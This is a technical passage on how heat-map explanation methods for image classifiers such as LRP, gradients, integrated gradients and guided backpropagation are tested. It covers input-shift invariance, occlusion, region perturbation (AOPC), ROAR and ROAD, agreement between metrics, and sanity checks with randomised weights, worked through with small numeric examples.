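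The first network had three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons and took pixels between 0 and 1. For the second, they subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that the values ran from −1 to 0, and adjusted the biases in the first layer to compensate. If m is the shift added to the pixels, the new bias of neuron j is:

```
b'_j = b_j − Σ_i w_ij · m_i
```

Each neuron in the first layer then has the same total as before, so nothing changes in the layers above. Both networks classified 98.3% of the digits correctly. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the heat maps should stay the same too, because only the coding of the pixels had changed. They call this requirement input invariance.

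The gradient meets this requirement, because the weights and active neurons are the same in both networks. So does guided backpropagation. Gradient times input and the basic LRP rule do not, and the small network shows why:

| Shift | Pixels | Score | Gradient | Basic rule | Share of the biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 5 | (3, −1) | (6, −1) | 0 |
| −1 | (1, 0) | 5 | (3, −1) | (3, 0) | 2 |
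| −2 | (0, −1) | 5 | (3, −1) | (0, 1) | 4 |

The pixel x2 goes from evidence against the class to irrelevant and then to evidence for it, although the network treats the image the same way each time. The z-plus rule's map also changes, from (3.33, 1.67) to (1.67, 0) with a shift of −1.

The effect is drastic on MNIST because, with pixels between 0 and 1, the background is 0 and all the relevance has to go to the ink. After the shift, fully inked pixels are 0 and the background gets relevance instead. So the choice of coding partly determines whether blank pixels can count as evidence. The flipping experiment of Bach and colleagues is more reliable on this point, because turning 3s into 8s by adding ink to blank areas shows something about the network itself.

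The heat map from integrated gradients depends on how the user defines the baseline. If the baseline is an image of zeros, the map changes with the shift. If it is an image filled with the darkest pixel value in the data, it shifts with the digits and the map stays the same. Kindermans and colleagues then made this second version fail too, by adding a picture of checkered boxes to every image and adjusting the biases to cancel it. The boxes appeared in the heat map even though they had no effect on the prediction.

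PatternAttribution, a method from *Learning how to explain neural networks*, passed both tests. It chooses its reference point based on how the inputs vary across the data set, which a constant shift doesn't change.

One could reply that these maps explain the score relative to different pictures. An input of zeros is a blank frame for the first network and a frame full of ink for the second. The basic rule divides the score relative to zero, so it isn't surprising that the division changes. Integrated gradients would stay unchanged if the baseline were the same picture in both cases, with the shift or the checkered boxes added to it whenever they are added to the input.

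That seems right, but it doesn't justify the usual interpretation of the maps. Most readers take positive relevance to mean that a pixel supports the class, without asking what zero stands for. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data in a standard way, which fixes the problem for some methods and some shifts, but they don't claim that it makes the maps reliable for every transformation.

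### When a failure on MNIST counts

The fault follows from the algebra of the first layer, and the same shift is possible in a network for photographs. MNIST makes the fault easy to see but doesn't cause it, so the objection about complex data does little to weaken this result.

This suggests that a failure on MNIST is more informative than a success. One clear failure on digits refutes the claim that a method gives faithful maps for ordinary neural networks, while a success shows only that the method does not fail everywhere. For example, guided backpropagation passes the input-shift test, even though its maps can stay almost the same when the upper layers are random.

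Failing a test on MNIST can be much stronger evidence than passing it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a method has a 50% chance of working on photographs. Suppose also that 95% of the methods that work on photographs pass on MNIST, and so do 80% of those that don't. Passing then raises the probability that the method works from 50% to only 54%, while failing lowers it to 20%.

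The asymmetry disappears if good methods often fail on MNIST. In April 2017 the deep learning researcher Ian Goodfellow complained on Twitter that the field was studying MNIST more than ever instead of moving on to harder data. François Chollet, who wrote the neural network library Keras, replied that many bad ideas work on MNIST and don't transfer to real computer vision, and that many good ideas, such as batch normalisation, don't work well on MNIST. If 60% of good methods and 50% of the others passed, a failure would lower the probability that a method is good from 50% to 44%.

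The point was about methods for training networks, where the main concern is accuracy, but it also applies to heat maps. A failure on MNIST matters for photographs if its cause is also present in networks that classify photographs. The deconvolution map that stayed the same for every rotation of a digit came from a network without pooling, so it is weak evidence about networks with pooling. The input shift does not have this limitation.

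Hobson describes another failure on digits. He wanted a classifier of dogs and wolves to base its decisions on the animals and not on the snow or grass around them. His idea was to mark the animals in the training images and reward the network for assigning relevance to the marked areas. He tried this on a similar problem based on MNIST, and the network learned to score well on the relevance measure without doing what he wanted. The failure does not seem specific to digits, since a network can adapt to any measure that is part of its training. But this was a single informal attempt, and a different setup might have worked.

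Fashion-MNIST was one response to the complaints of 2017. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf of the online retailer Zalando released it that August as a direct replacement for MNIST, with the same image size and number of images. It has ten classes of clothing, shoes and bags. It solves only some of the problems with testing heat maps on MNIST. The items have shades of grey and are harder to classify, but each still sits alone on an empty background.

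### How interpretability research tests its methods

Testing on easy data is part of a wider problem with evaluation. Filan (2023) interviewed Stephen Casper, a PhD student at MIT, about his series of blog posts assessing interpretability research from an engineer's point of view. For one post, Casper searched the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference, for titles containing "interpretability". He found four and concluded that none tested its method in a way that an engineer would find convincing. One simply asserted that its heat maps were better than the alternatives.

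Four papers are a very small sample, and a search of titles misses most work on heat maps. Casper chose this approach to avoid picking out bad examples, and he didn't claim that the papers were worthless. He also applied a demanding standard by asking whether a method helps someone do something useful with a network. A heat map could be faithful and still fail that standard.

Casper also criticised researchers for demonstrating their tools only on small networks and simple tasks such as MNIST. He thought small experiments could be worthwhile if there was a realistic path from them to larger systems. His objection to judging explanations by intuition is related, because such judgements favour methods that explain simple mechanisms people already understand, and digits are a clear case.

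Casper also complained that researchers usually invent their own tests, which lets them choose measures that favour their methods. Pixel flipping partly fits this description, since the people who proposed LRP also proposed the test, and for a linear classifier, flipping pixels by relevance is the best possible order. But they were open about the bias from using digits and published enough detail for others to criticise the test. Casper preferred tests with practical tasks, such as finding a flaw that researchers had planted in a network.

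## Testing heat maps on photographs by destroying image regions

Flipping has no clear meaning for a pixel in a colour photograph, so a test on photographs needs a replacement for the part it removes. Such tests often remove small regions rather than single pixels, because changing one pixel out of 50,000 usually has little effect on the score.

### Occlusion

Occlusion measures the importance of an image region directly, by covering it with a patch, running the network again and recording how far the class score falls. Repeating this with the patch in every position gives a heat map. Zeiler and Fergus did this with a grey square in 2013. Occlusion works with any classifier, since it needs only the output.

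The drawback is that each position of the patch takes a forward pass. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) slides a 50-by-50-pixel patch over a 224-by-224-pixel image in steps of three pixels, so a single map takes thousands of passes. LRP takes one forward pass and one backward pass.

In the small network with pixels (2, 1), we can cover a pixel by setting it to 0:

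```
nothing covered:  f(2, 1) = 5
x1 covered:       f(0, 1) = 0     fall of 5
x2 covered:       f(2, 0) = 4     fall of 1
both covered:     f(0, 0) = 0     fall of 5
```

The occlusion map is (5, 1). Its values add up to 6 rather than the score of 5, because the effect of covering one pixel depends on whether the other is visible. For example, covering x2 changes nothing once x1 is covered.

The colour of the patch also matters. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compares eight ways of colouring the covered segments of a photograph. Filling each segment with its own average colour hid less from the classifier than using one colour for all of them, whichever colour that was, because a piece of blue sky filled with its average blue, for example, still looks like sky. The difference grew when the segments were smaller and therefore more uniform.

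### Region perturbation

Region perturbation removes parts of an image to test heat maps made by other methods, whereas occlusion removes them to make a heat map. Samek and colleagues divide the image into a grid of regions and rank the regions using the heat map. They replace every pixel in the top region with a random value drawn from a uniform distribution and record the class score. Then they do the same to the next region, without restoring the earlier ones. If the heat map is right, the score should fall quickly.

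Their measure is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

```
AOPC = 1/(L+1) · ⟨ Σ_{k=0..L} [ f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ] ⟩
```

Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, and L is the number of replacements. The angle brackets stand for the average over all test images. An early fall in the classifier's score counts in every later term of the sum, so a good ranking has a large AOPC.

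We can compute the AOPC for the small network, using 0 in place of noise. Removing x1 first gives the scores 5, 0 and 0, and an AOPC of (0 + 5 + 5)/3 = 3.33. Removing x2 first gives 5, 4 and 0, and an AOPC of (0 + 1 + 5)/3 = 2. Gradient saliency and all the LRP rules rank x1 first and get 3.33. The deconvolution map of (0, 3) ranks x2 first and gets 2.

AOPC is measured in units of the class score. Doubling the weights of the output neuron would double AOPC without changing any ranking, so comparisons are safest within a single network. Samek and colleagues also tracked AOPC while a network learned to classify CIFAR-10 images, and found that it correlated with the network's performance. They suggest that heat maps could help to judge a network without labelled data. Some of the correlation may arise because a better-trained network gives higher scores, which can then drop by more.

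### The comparison on three sets of photographs

Samek and colleagues used two existing networks, both with the design that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. One was trained on the ILSVRC classes. The other was trained to recognize 205 kinds of scene, such as "abbey" and "volcano", using about 2.4 million images from the MIT Places data set. They tested the scene network on new images from MIT Places and on SUN397, a separate collection of scenes, keeping only images whose labels were among the 205.

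They took 5,040 images from each of the three data sets and explained the network's predicted class for each image. The regions were 9 by 9 pixels, and 100 steps replaced 15.7% of the image. They repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance, and compared each map's order of regions with a random order.

LRP had the largest AOPC on all three data sets. Deconvolution came second and was clearly better than the random order. Samek and colleagues published these results only as curves, so the sizes of the differences are hard to state exactly.

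They tested LRP with alpha = 2 and beta = −1, and with epsilon at 0.01 and at 100, the same settings as in the first LRP paper. The epsilon rule did slightly better overall than the alpha-beta rule, but an epsilon of 100 did much better than 0.01. In further tests, an epsilon of 1 did better than 100. The stabiliser absorbs some relevance, so the versions of LRP that did best do not fully conserve it. Filtering out weak or unstable relevance may have helped more than making the pixels' relevance add up to the score.

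The further tests used regions of 1, 3, 5 and 19 pixels on a side. The epsilon rule was best at every size, but deconvolution came second, ahead of gradient saliency, only with regions of 9 or 19 pixels. Samek and colleagues connect this result with the networks' filters, which are 11 pixels wide. Deconvolution maps often look like pictures of filters, and a large region can destroy a whole pattern that a filter detects.

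All the maps had a larger advantage over the random order on ILSVRC than on the two scene collections. The proposed explanation is that cluttered scenes contain evidence almost everywhere, so a random region is often a fairly good one to destroy.

### Judging a map by its file size

Samek and colleagues also compared the complexity of the maps by saving them as image files. Compression works well on simple pictures and poorly on noise, so a smaller file suggests a simpler map. The average sizes in their 2015 preprint were:

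| Data set | Format | Gradient saliency | Deconvolution | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | PNG | 183 KB | 166 KB | 154 KB |
| ILSVRC | PNG | 177 KB | 164 KB | 154 KB |
| MIT Places | PNG | 183 KB | 167 KB | 155 KB |
| SUN397 | JPEG | 25 KB | 20 KB | 14 KB |
| ILSVRC | JPEG | 22 KB | 18 KB | 13 KB |
| MIT Places | JPEG | 25 KB | 20 KB | 14 KB |

The methods rank in the same order as for AOPC, and LRP had the smallest PNG file for almost every image. But file size doesn't measure what the network used. A blank map would have the smallest file of all, and a faithful map would have to be complex if the network relied on details scattered across the image. Samek and colleagues call complexity an auxiliary criterion, which seems about right.

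### Gradient saliency below the random order

Gradient saliency did worse than the random order on SUN397 but clearly better on MIT Places, at least for the first steps, although the same network classified both sets of images.

Samek and colleagues attribute this to the network's training on MIT Places, since SUN397 images lie further from those training images. They argue that the class score may vary arbitrarily where the network has had little training, and that derivatives pick up these local variations. LRP and deconvolution describe the image more globally, so these variations should affect them less.

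This is plausible, since gradients can differ a lot between images that look identical. But Samek and colleagues did not measure how far the SUN397 images were from the training data, or check whether saliency did worse on the more distant ones. They described the example saliency maps as close to random on both scene collections, so those maps did not show the difference between the two.

The explanation also does not easily explain why saliency did worse than the random order. If unreliable derivatives had turned the map into noise, it should have ranked regions about as well as the random order. To do worse, it must give high ranks to regions that matter less than average when destroyed. One possible reason is that a random order spreads the noise over the whole picture, while a saliency map may concentrate it in a few places and leave the rest intact. SUN397 could also differ from MIT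 Places in its mixture of scenes or the amount of clutter.

Training a second network on SUN397 and testing it on both collections would help show whether distance from the training data is the cause. If it is, the result should reverse, with saliency doing well on SUN397 and badly on MIT Places.

### A test designed by the authors of LRP

Samek and colleagues, who had all co-written the LRP paper, argue that region perturbation does not favour LRP, because it assumes only that a good map ranks pixels by their relevance to the classification, which has nothing to do with conservation. They think the setup was slightly unfavourable to LRP, because LRP treats a score of 0 as the point of greatest uncertainty, but in a network trained on many classes that point probably has a positive score.

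The argument is convincing about conservation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that some metrics check whether a map's values add up to the change in the score, and methods built to have this property pass automatically. Region perturbation is not circular in this way. The experiments also used other researchers' networks unchanged and used LRP settings that had not been tuned.

But gradient saliency was still at a disadvantage. Derivatives describe the effect of tiny changes, but the test replaces whole regions with noise. Samek and colleagues say that sensitivity analysis addresses a slightly different problem. Their saliency maps also have no signs, so a region with strong evidence against the class can rank as high as one with strong evidence for it, and destroying the evidence against the class could raise the score. LRP ranks regions with strong evidence against the class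 last. Including gradient times input, which has signs, would have shown how much of LRP's lead came from this difference.

### Noise and the training distribution

Squares of coloured noise make a photograph unlike the training data, so its score may fall even if they cover nothing important.

Samek and colleagues chose uniform noise because they count a region as highly relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score. They also feared that a more realistic replacement would introduce the biases of the model that generated it. The test uses the same kind of noise for every map. Destroying regions in random order provides a further control, since it damages just as much of the image.

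These controls are not enough, because how unfamiliar an altered image is depends on the arrangement of the noise as well as how much of the image it covers. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) reports that the fall in the score depends both on the information in the altered pixels and on how isolated they are. A map that scatters its top pixels could therefore get a good result partly because altering them produces unfamiliar images.

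One remedy is to replace the removed pixels with something more natural. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* describes a test that does this by inpainting, which estimates the pixels from their surroundings. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, integrated gradients made the score fall fastest at first, but the score then levelled off. The review connects this with adversarial examples, in which small changes mislead a network, and reports that occlusion and LRP did not have this problem. So even with inpainting, a fast fall in the score can have more than one cause.

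### Retraining after removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed a more thorough remedy called remove and retrain (ROAR). In every training and test image, ROAR replaces the pixels that a method ranks highest with the average colour, then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. Because the new network was trained on images with such gaps, low accuracy suggests that useful information is gone.

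They first measured how much unfamiliarity matters by removing 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs at random. The original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a retrained network reached 63.53%, so missing information cannot explain most of the original network's drop. The original network may still have lost evidence it relied on, because the new network could learn to use other evidence. Samek and colleagues altered only 15.7% of each image, so the effect of unfamiliarity was probably smaller in their test.

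An artificial data set shows the advantage of retraining more clearly. Only four of its 16 features carry information, and Hooker and colleagues removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they had removed all 12 uninformative features, 75% of the total, and started on the informative ones.

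They then tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on ImageNet and two smaller collections, of birds and food, training five networks for each setting. Lower accuracy means that the ranking found more of the useful pixels. These are some of the ImageNet results:

| Ranking | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.65% | 69.13% | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 72.89% | 71.61% | 65.94% |
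| Gradient | 72.94% | 70.97% | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 73.17% | 72.03% | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 72.29% | 71.18% | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradient) | 69.35% | 41.55% | 11.09% |
| VarGrad (gradient) | 69.24% | 39.23% | 10.41% |

The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation mostly did worse than removing pixels at random, though guided backpropagation did slightly better than random when only 10% of the pixels were removed. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not help. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better.

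The result for gradients does not count fully against gradient saliency, because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by the signed derivative, which put strongly negative derivatives last, while a saliency map uses absolute values. When they squared the estimates, which gives the same ranking as absolute values, all three methods did slightly better than random. They did not test LRP, so the experiment can't confirm or refute its first place in the earlier comparison.

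Retraining also changes what the test measures. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that the result comes from a series of new networks, so it shows more about which features of the data set are useful than about the network that the heat map explained. If two parts of an image carry the same information, removing one may not lower the new network's accuracy, even if the original network relied entirely on the removed part. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both limits, but reply that when accuracy does drop, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too.

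Another problem is that the gaps can reveal the class. If a map marks the outline of a dog, removing those pixels leaves a dog-shaped gap, which the new network can learn to recognise. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that information leaking through the shape of the removed pixels strongly affected the results. This leakage could help explain why accuracy stayed so high after the removal of pixels marked by guided backpropagation, which tends to trace outlines.

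An alternative, remove and debias (ROAD), fills each gap with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels, which makes the gap's shape hard to detect. It needs no retraining, reduces computation by up to 99%, and ranks explanation methods more consistently. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that generic processing of a finished heat map can still change the test result.

Smoothing is an example of such processing. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10. With integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were removed. The methods with the smoothest maps did best, and blurring the paper's own maps raised them to the same level. A retrained network can probably infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but not a whole missing object.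 Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects. Some of these methods' large lead may therefore come from removing pixels in compact areas.

### How consistently the tests rank methods

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, checked whether different versions of the test agree, using a single convolutional network that classified 86% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They compared gradient saliency, gradient times input, deep Taylor decomposition and DeepSHAP, which is related to DeepLIFT. The network had no biases, so gradient times input was equivalent to the epsilon rule. They used an edge detector, which ignores the network, as a control.

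They computed AOPC for all 10,000 test images, replacing one pixel at a time. One pixel takes up about the same fraction of a CIFAR-10 image as a 9-by-9 region does of an ILSVRC photograph. Gradient times input came first when the replacement was the average colour, and DeepSHAP came first when the replacements were random colours. Deep Taylor decomposition, which belongs to the LRP family, tied with gradient saliency when the average colour was used and fell behind it when random colours were used. So LRP's advantage over gradient saliency depends on the propagation rule and the replacement colour.

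Tomsett and colleagues also removed the least relevant pixels first. If the map is good, the score should then fall slowly. This test reversed the ranking, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition now doing best and gradient times input coming last.

They suggest two reasons. The first is that edge-like maps give low values to large areas of even colour, and replacing such an area with the average colour removes little information. The second is that gradient times input and DeepSHAP give some pixels negative values, and the test removes the most negative ones first. Removing them should raise the score, but the network was already more than 99% confident on most images, so the score could rise only slightly. Both methods did better than random on the 1,600 images where the network was at most 80% confident.

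To see whether a test ranks the methods in the same order from one image to the next, Tomsett and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement from psychology:

```
α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)
```

The agreement score is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no more than by chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, for AOPC after 100 steps with the average colour. Without the edge detector, which was easy to rank, the value fell to 0.37. When random colours also replaced the average colour, it fell to 0.13.

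Despite these numbers, the average AOPC of each method over thousands of images was very precise, so a study can establish which method does best overall for one network and one replacement. Samek and colleagues reported this kind of result. It does not show which map to trust for a particular photograph, and a different method may do best with another replacement. Tomsett and colleagues tested only one network and one data set, and they present their results as an illustration of what can go wrong.

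### Recent practice

Researchers still use these tests, often with several replacements. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its results over black, average-coloured and blurred replacements. Averaging reduces the influence of any one choice, but it can hide that a method wins with one replacement and loses with another.

*MambaLIFT* (2026), which explains an image network called VMamba, reports the results for each pixel replacement separately because the scores depend on the replacement. Its main test, on 1,000 images, used the average colour. Fixing this choice in advance prevents researchers from picking whichever replacement favours their method. In that test, MambaLIFT scored higher than MambaLRP, a version of LRP for similar networks, in both configurations tested. The evaluation then repeats the comparison with blurred pixels.

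The result of a comparison can also depend on how much of the image is removed. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) compares its masks with occlusion in two tests, one deleting pixels in order of importance and the other restoring them. Noise computed for each image replaces the missing pixels. Occlusion did better when few pixels had been deleted or restored, but the new masks did better over the full range. Samek and colleagues stopped after removing 15.7% of the image, so their result covers only the top of each ranking.

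*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises a heat map directly for the deletion and restoration curves. A high score on those curves then mainly shows that the optimisation worked, so evidence of faithfulness has to come from other tests. The paper includes some, such as checking how much the map changes when noise distorts the network's layers.

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter et al. (2026) treat perturbation results as complementary evidence about what a model relies on, not as a definitive measure of quality. This is sensible, given how often the rankings change.

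### What a fall in the score measures

Even with better replacements and retraining, all of these tests define importance as the effect of a particular change, and a heat map may describe something else.

In the small network, the basic LRP rule gives x2 a relevance of −1, yet setting x2 to 0 lowers the score from 5 to 4. Other replacements give other answers:

| Value that replaces x2 = 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 2 |
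|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4 | 5 | 5.33 | 4 |

x2 looks like evidence for the class, evidence against it or irrelevant, depending on what replaces it. The basic rule correctly describes how the active units combine for this image, but removing x2 switches h2 off. A test based on removal would therefore count the negative relevance as a mistake, even though the rule and the test measure different things.

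Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that tests of faithfulness disagree because it is not clear exactly what a heat map means about the model. Everyone agrees that an explanation should represent the model accurately, but the designers of a test have to decide what the map means by choosing which altered inputs to compare, what response counts in the map's favour and how to combine the results. AOPC, for example, compares images with the top regions replaced, counts a fall in the score as favourable and takes the average.

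One of the criteria they analyse is infidelity, which measures how well a map φ predicts the effect of subtracting a change I from the input:

```
infidelity = average of ( φ·I − [ f(x) − f(x − I) ] )²
```

Lower is better. For the small network, we can compare the gradient, (3, −1), with the occlusion map divided by the pixel values, (2.5, 1). If we change one pixel at a time, the results are:

| Change | Infidelity of the gradient | Infidelity of occlusion |
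|---|---|---|
| Lower a pixel by 0.1 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Set a pixel to 0 | 2.5 | 0 |

The gradient perfectly predicts the effect of small changes, and occlusion perfectly predicts the effect of removing single pixels. Their disagreement is not due to measurement error, so more data would not resolve it.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of test has to be justified by what the explanation is for. Their example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to state the main reasons. The same reasoning applies to heat maps. A chemist who wants to modify a compound slightly needs a map that predicts the effects of small changes. Someone who suspects that a classifier relies on grass to recognise an animal should test the map by replacing the grass with other realistic backgrounds, because replacing it with coloured noise may give little evidence of that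 reliance.

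## Whether a heat map depends on what the network learned

Region perturbation tests a heat map by changing the image, but it is also possible to test one by changing the network. If a map explains a trained network's prediction, it should change when someone replaces the weights with random numbers, because the network then no longer recognises anything. A map that stays the same must reflect something else, such as the image or the layout of the layers.

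Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this requirement into two tests.

### Random weights and random labels

In the first test, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights. In one version, they started with the output layer and worked down, one layer at a time, until the whole network was random. In the other, they randomised a single layer and left the rest trained. After each step, they made a new map and compared it with the original.

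The second test shuffles the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 may have the label 7, and trains new networks on them. Large networks can memorise wrong labels, and these learned more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than guessing on new images. A heat map that depends on how images relate to their labels should therefore look different for these networks than for normally trained ones.

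One of the group was Ian Goodfellow, who had complained about the field's reliance on MNIST the year before. They used MNIST too, but alongside other data:

| Network | Data | Test accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, a deep convolutional network | ImageNet | – |
| Two convolutional and two fully connected layers | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | 99.2% |
| Fully connected, hidden layers of 2,500 and 1,500 units | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | 98.7% |

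They used several measures of similarity between maps. Spearman's rank correlation, computed on both signed and absolute values, compares how two maps rank the pixels. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps patch by patch, and another measure compares the directions of their edges.

### Which maps changed

The maps from gradient saliency and GradCAM changed substantially in both tests. GradCAM uses the gradient to weight the feature maps of the last convolutional layer and gives a coarse map. Randomizing the weights hardly changed the maps from guided backpropagation or Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the GradCAM map. In the label test, the guided backpropagation map changed visibly but still gave positive values to most of a handwritten 0.

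The results for gradient times input and integrated gradients depend on the measure. On Inception v3, the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The correlation of absolute values did not, and a person could still make out the photographed bird in the heat maps after several more blocks of layers were randomized.

Both methods multiply by the pixel values, which probably explains this. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random numbers instead of the gradient, and found that the structure of the image dominated the result. The effect is especially strong on MNIST, where the background is 0. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues likewise found that multiplying by the pixel values gives similar maps whatever the network's parameters are, and that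 conclusions about images do not carry over directly to text.

An edge detector, which uses no network, gave pictures strikingly similar to some of the heat maps. Adebayo and colleagues warn that anyone judging such maps by eye risks confirmation bias.

Convolution itself may produce some of these edges. In a network with one 3-by-3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. In an area of even colour, these units are all in the same state, so the gradient is constant. Near an edge, the pattern of active units changes, and so does the gradient, even if the filter is random.

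Nie and colleagues had found large changes in guided backpropagation's maps when they randomised an early layer, but Adebayo and colleagues reported almost no change whichever layer they randomised. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) traced the disagreement to a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that kept the maps identical for early layers. Their finding that the maps barely change when upper layers are randomised still stands, because both of the other groups obtained it independently.

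Adebayo and colleagues tested LRP only in an appendix, on MNIST, with the epsilon rule. Their results are not evidence about the z-plus rule or the rest of the alpha-beta family.

### One map for a cat and a dog

Sixt and colleagues tested a much wider range of LRP rules. They used VGG-16 and the residual network ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet, and a small CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers. They took 200 validation images for each.

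Randomising only the last layer of VGG-16 barely changed the maps from deconvolution, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP (SSIM close to 1). The last layer turns features into class scores, so a map that does not depend on it cannot show why the network chose one class over another.

They also tested this without damaging the network. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, they used the z-plus rule to explain the scores for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". The two maps looked identical. They scaled both maps to run from 0 to 1 and measured a difference of 0.000371 in the L1 norm, which is based on absolute differences. They then compared the map for each image's true class with the map for a random class. The SSIM was again very close to 1 for the affected methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

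### Why the maps converge

In the small network, pixels (2, 1) give hidden activations (3, 1, 0). The first class has score weights (2, −1, 1), so its score is 5. A second class with score weights (1, 2, 0) would also score 5, but its score would depend on the hidden units very differently.

| Rule | Map for the first class | Map for the second class | Angle between the maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | (6, −1) | (−2, 7) | 115° |
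| z-plus | (3.33, 1.67) | (2, 3) | 30° |

Under the z-plus rule, h1 always splits its relevance 2 to 1 between the pixels, and h2 always passes all of its relevance to x2. For any class with a positive score, the map is a mixture of these two patterns.

A deep network repeats this restriction at every layer. We can write the backward pass of LRP as a product of matrices, one per layer:

```
map = Z₁ · Z₂ · ... · Z_L · r
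```

Here r is the relevance at the top, which depends on the class. The entry of Z in row i and column j is the share of neuron j's relevance that goes to its input i. Under the z-plus rule, none of these shares is negative, and without biases each column sums to 1.

Suppose that each layer has two neurons and the same matrix, and that all the relevance for "cat" starts at the first neuron and all the relevance for "dog" at the second:

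```
Z = | 0.8  0.3 |
    | 0.2  0.7 |
```

| Layers passed | Relevance for "cat" | Relevance for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.7) |
| 3 | (0.65, 0.35) | (0.525, 0.475) |
| 10 | (0.6004, 0.3996) | (0.5994, 0.4006) |

Each layer multiplies the gap between the two by 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. When the shares are non-negative and sum to 1, the absolute value of this factor is at most 1. The basic rule has no such limit, because its shares can be negative or greater than 1. If the first row were 1.5 and −0.5, the gap would double at each layer.

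In the limit, the product of the matrices has rank one, meaning that all its columns point in the same direction. We can then write it as a column vector c times a row vector γᵀ, and for any starting relevance r:

```
C · r = c · (γᵀ · r) = (a single number) · c
```

The class affects only the single number, which sets the scale and sign of the map. People don't see a change of scale because they normalise heat maps before looking at them. The sign can still flip, and Sixt and colleagues sometimes saw this when they randomised the last layer. The pattern c depends on the image and on the weights of the lower layers, since these determine the shares, so different photographs get different maps.

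Sixt and colleagues prove the convergence for non-negative matrices in general. Multiplying by another matrix makes every column of the new product a non-negative mixture of the old columns, so it lies inside the cone they span. The widest angle between columns therefore can't grow, and they prove that it shrinks to zero. The theorem requires the sequence of matrices to approach a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles.

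A convolution with 1-by-1 filters never mixes different positions, so the matrix columns for different positions stay at right angles and the relevance converges only within each position. Larger filters mix neighbouring positions, so the relevance converges across the whole image, though more slowly than in fully connected layers. The last convolutional layers of ResNet-50 have a grid of only 7 by 7 positions, so a few successive 3-by-3 convolutions are enough to mix them all.

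### How quickly it happens

The theorem is about infinitely many layers, but VGG-16 has only 16 with weights. Sixt and colleagues therefore simulated chains of random matrices with the sizes of VGG-16's layers, treating each convolution as having 1-by-1 filters. When the matrices were non-negative, the columns of their product aligned exponentially fast and were the same up to rounding error after seven multiplications.

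They also measured convergence in trained networks. They twice replaced the relevance at an upper layer with random numbers and propagated both versions down. If the cosine of the angle between the two results is close to 1, the starting relevance has almost no influence on the pattern. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the cosine rose to at least 0.99 for most of the modified methods. This measurement doesn't randomise the network or use SSIM, so the later criticisms of those two choices don't apply to it.

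### Which rules the argument covers

| Method | Does the map converge? |
|---|---|
| z-plus rule, deep Taylor decomposition | Yes, as the theorem predicts |
| Alpha-beta rule, α = 2, β = −1 | Yes, in the experiments |
| Alpha-beta rule, α = 5, β = −4 | Less on VGG-16, considerably on ResNet-50 |
| PatternAttribution | Yes, in the experiments, but more slowly |
| Basic rule | No |
| DeepLIFT | No |

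The alpha-beta rule with a negative beta can produce negative shares, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Its maps still converged with the most common settings. Larger values reduce the convergence but make the maps noisier.

The basic rule avoids this problem because it is the same as gradient times input in these networks, and the gradient doesn't converge. The epsilon rule with a small epsilon gives nearly the same map, so it should avoid the problem too. PatternAttribution had passed the input-shift tests of Kindermans and colleagues, so passing one test of this kind doesn't guarantee passing another.

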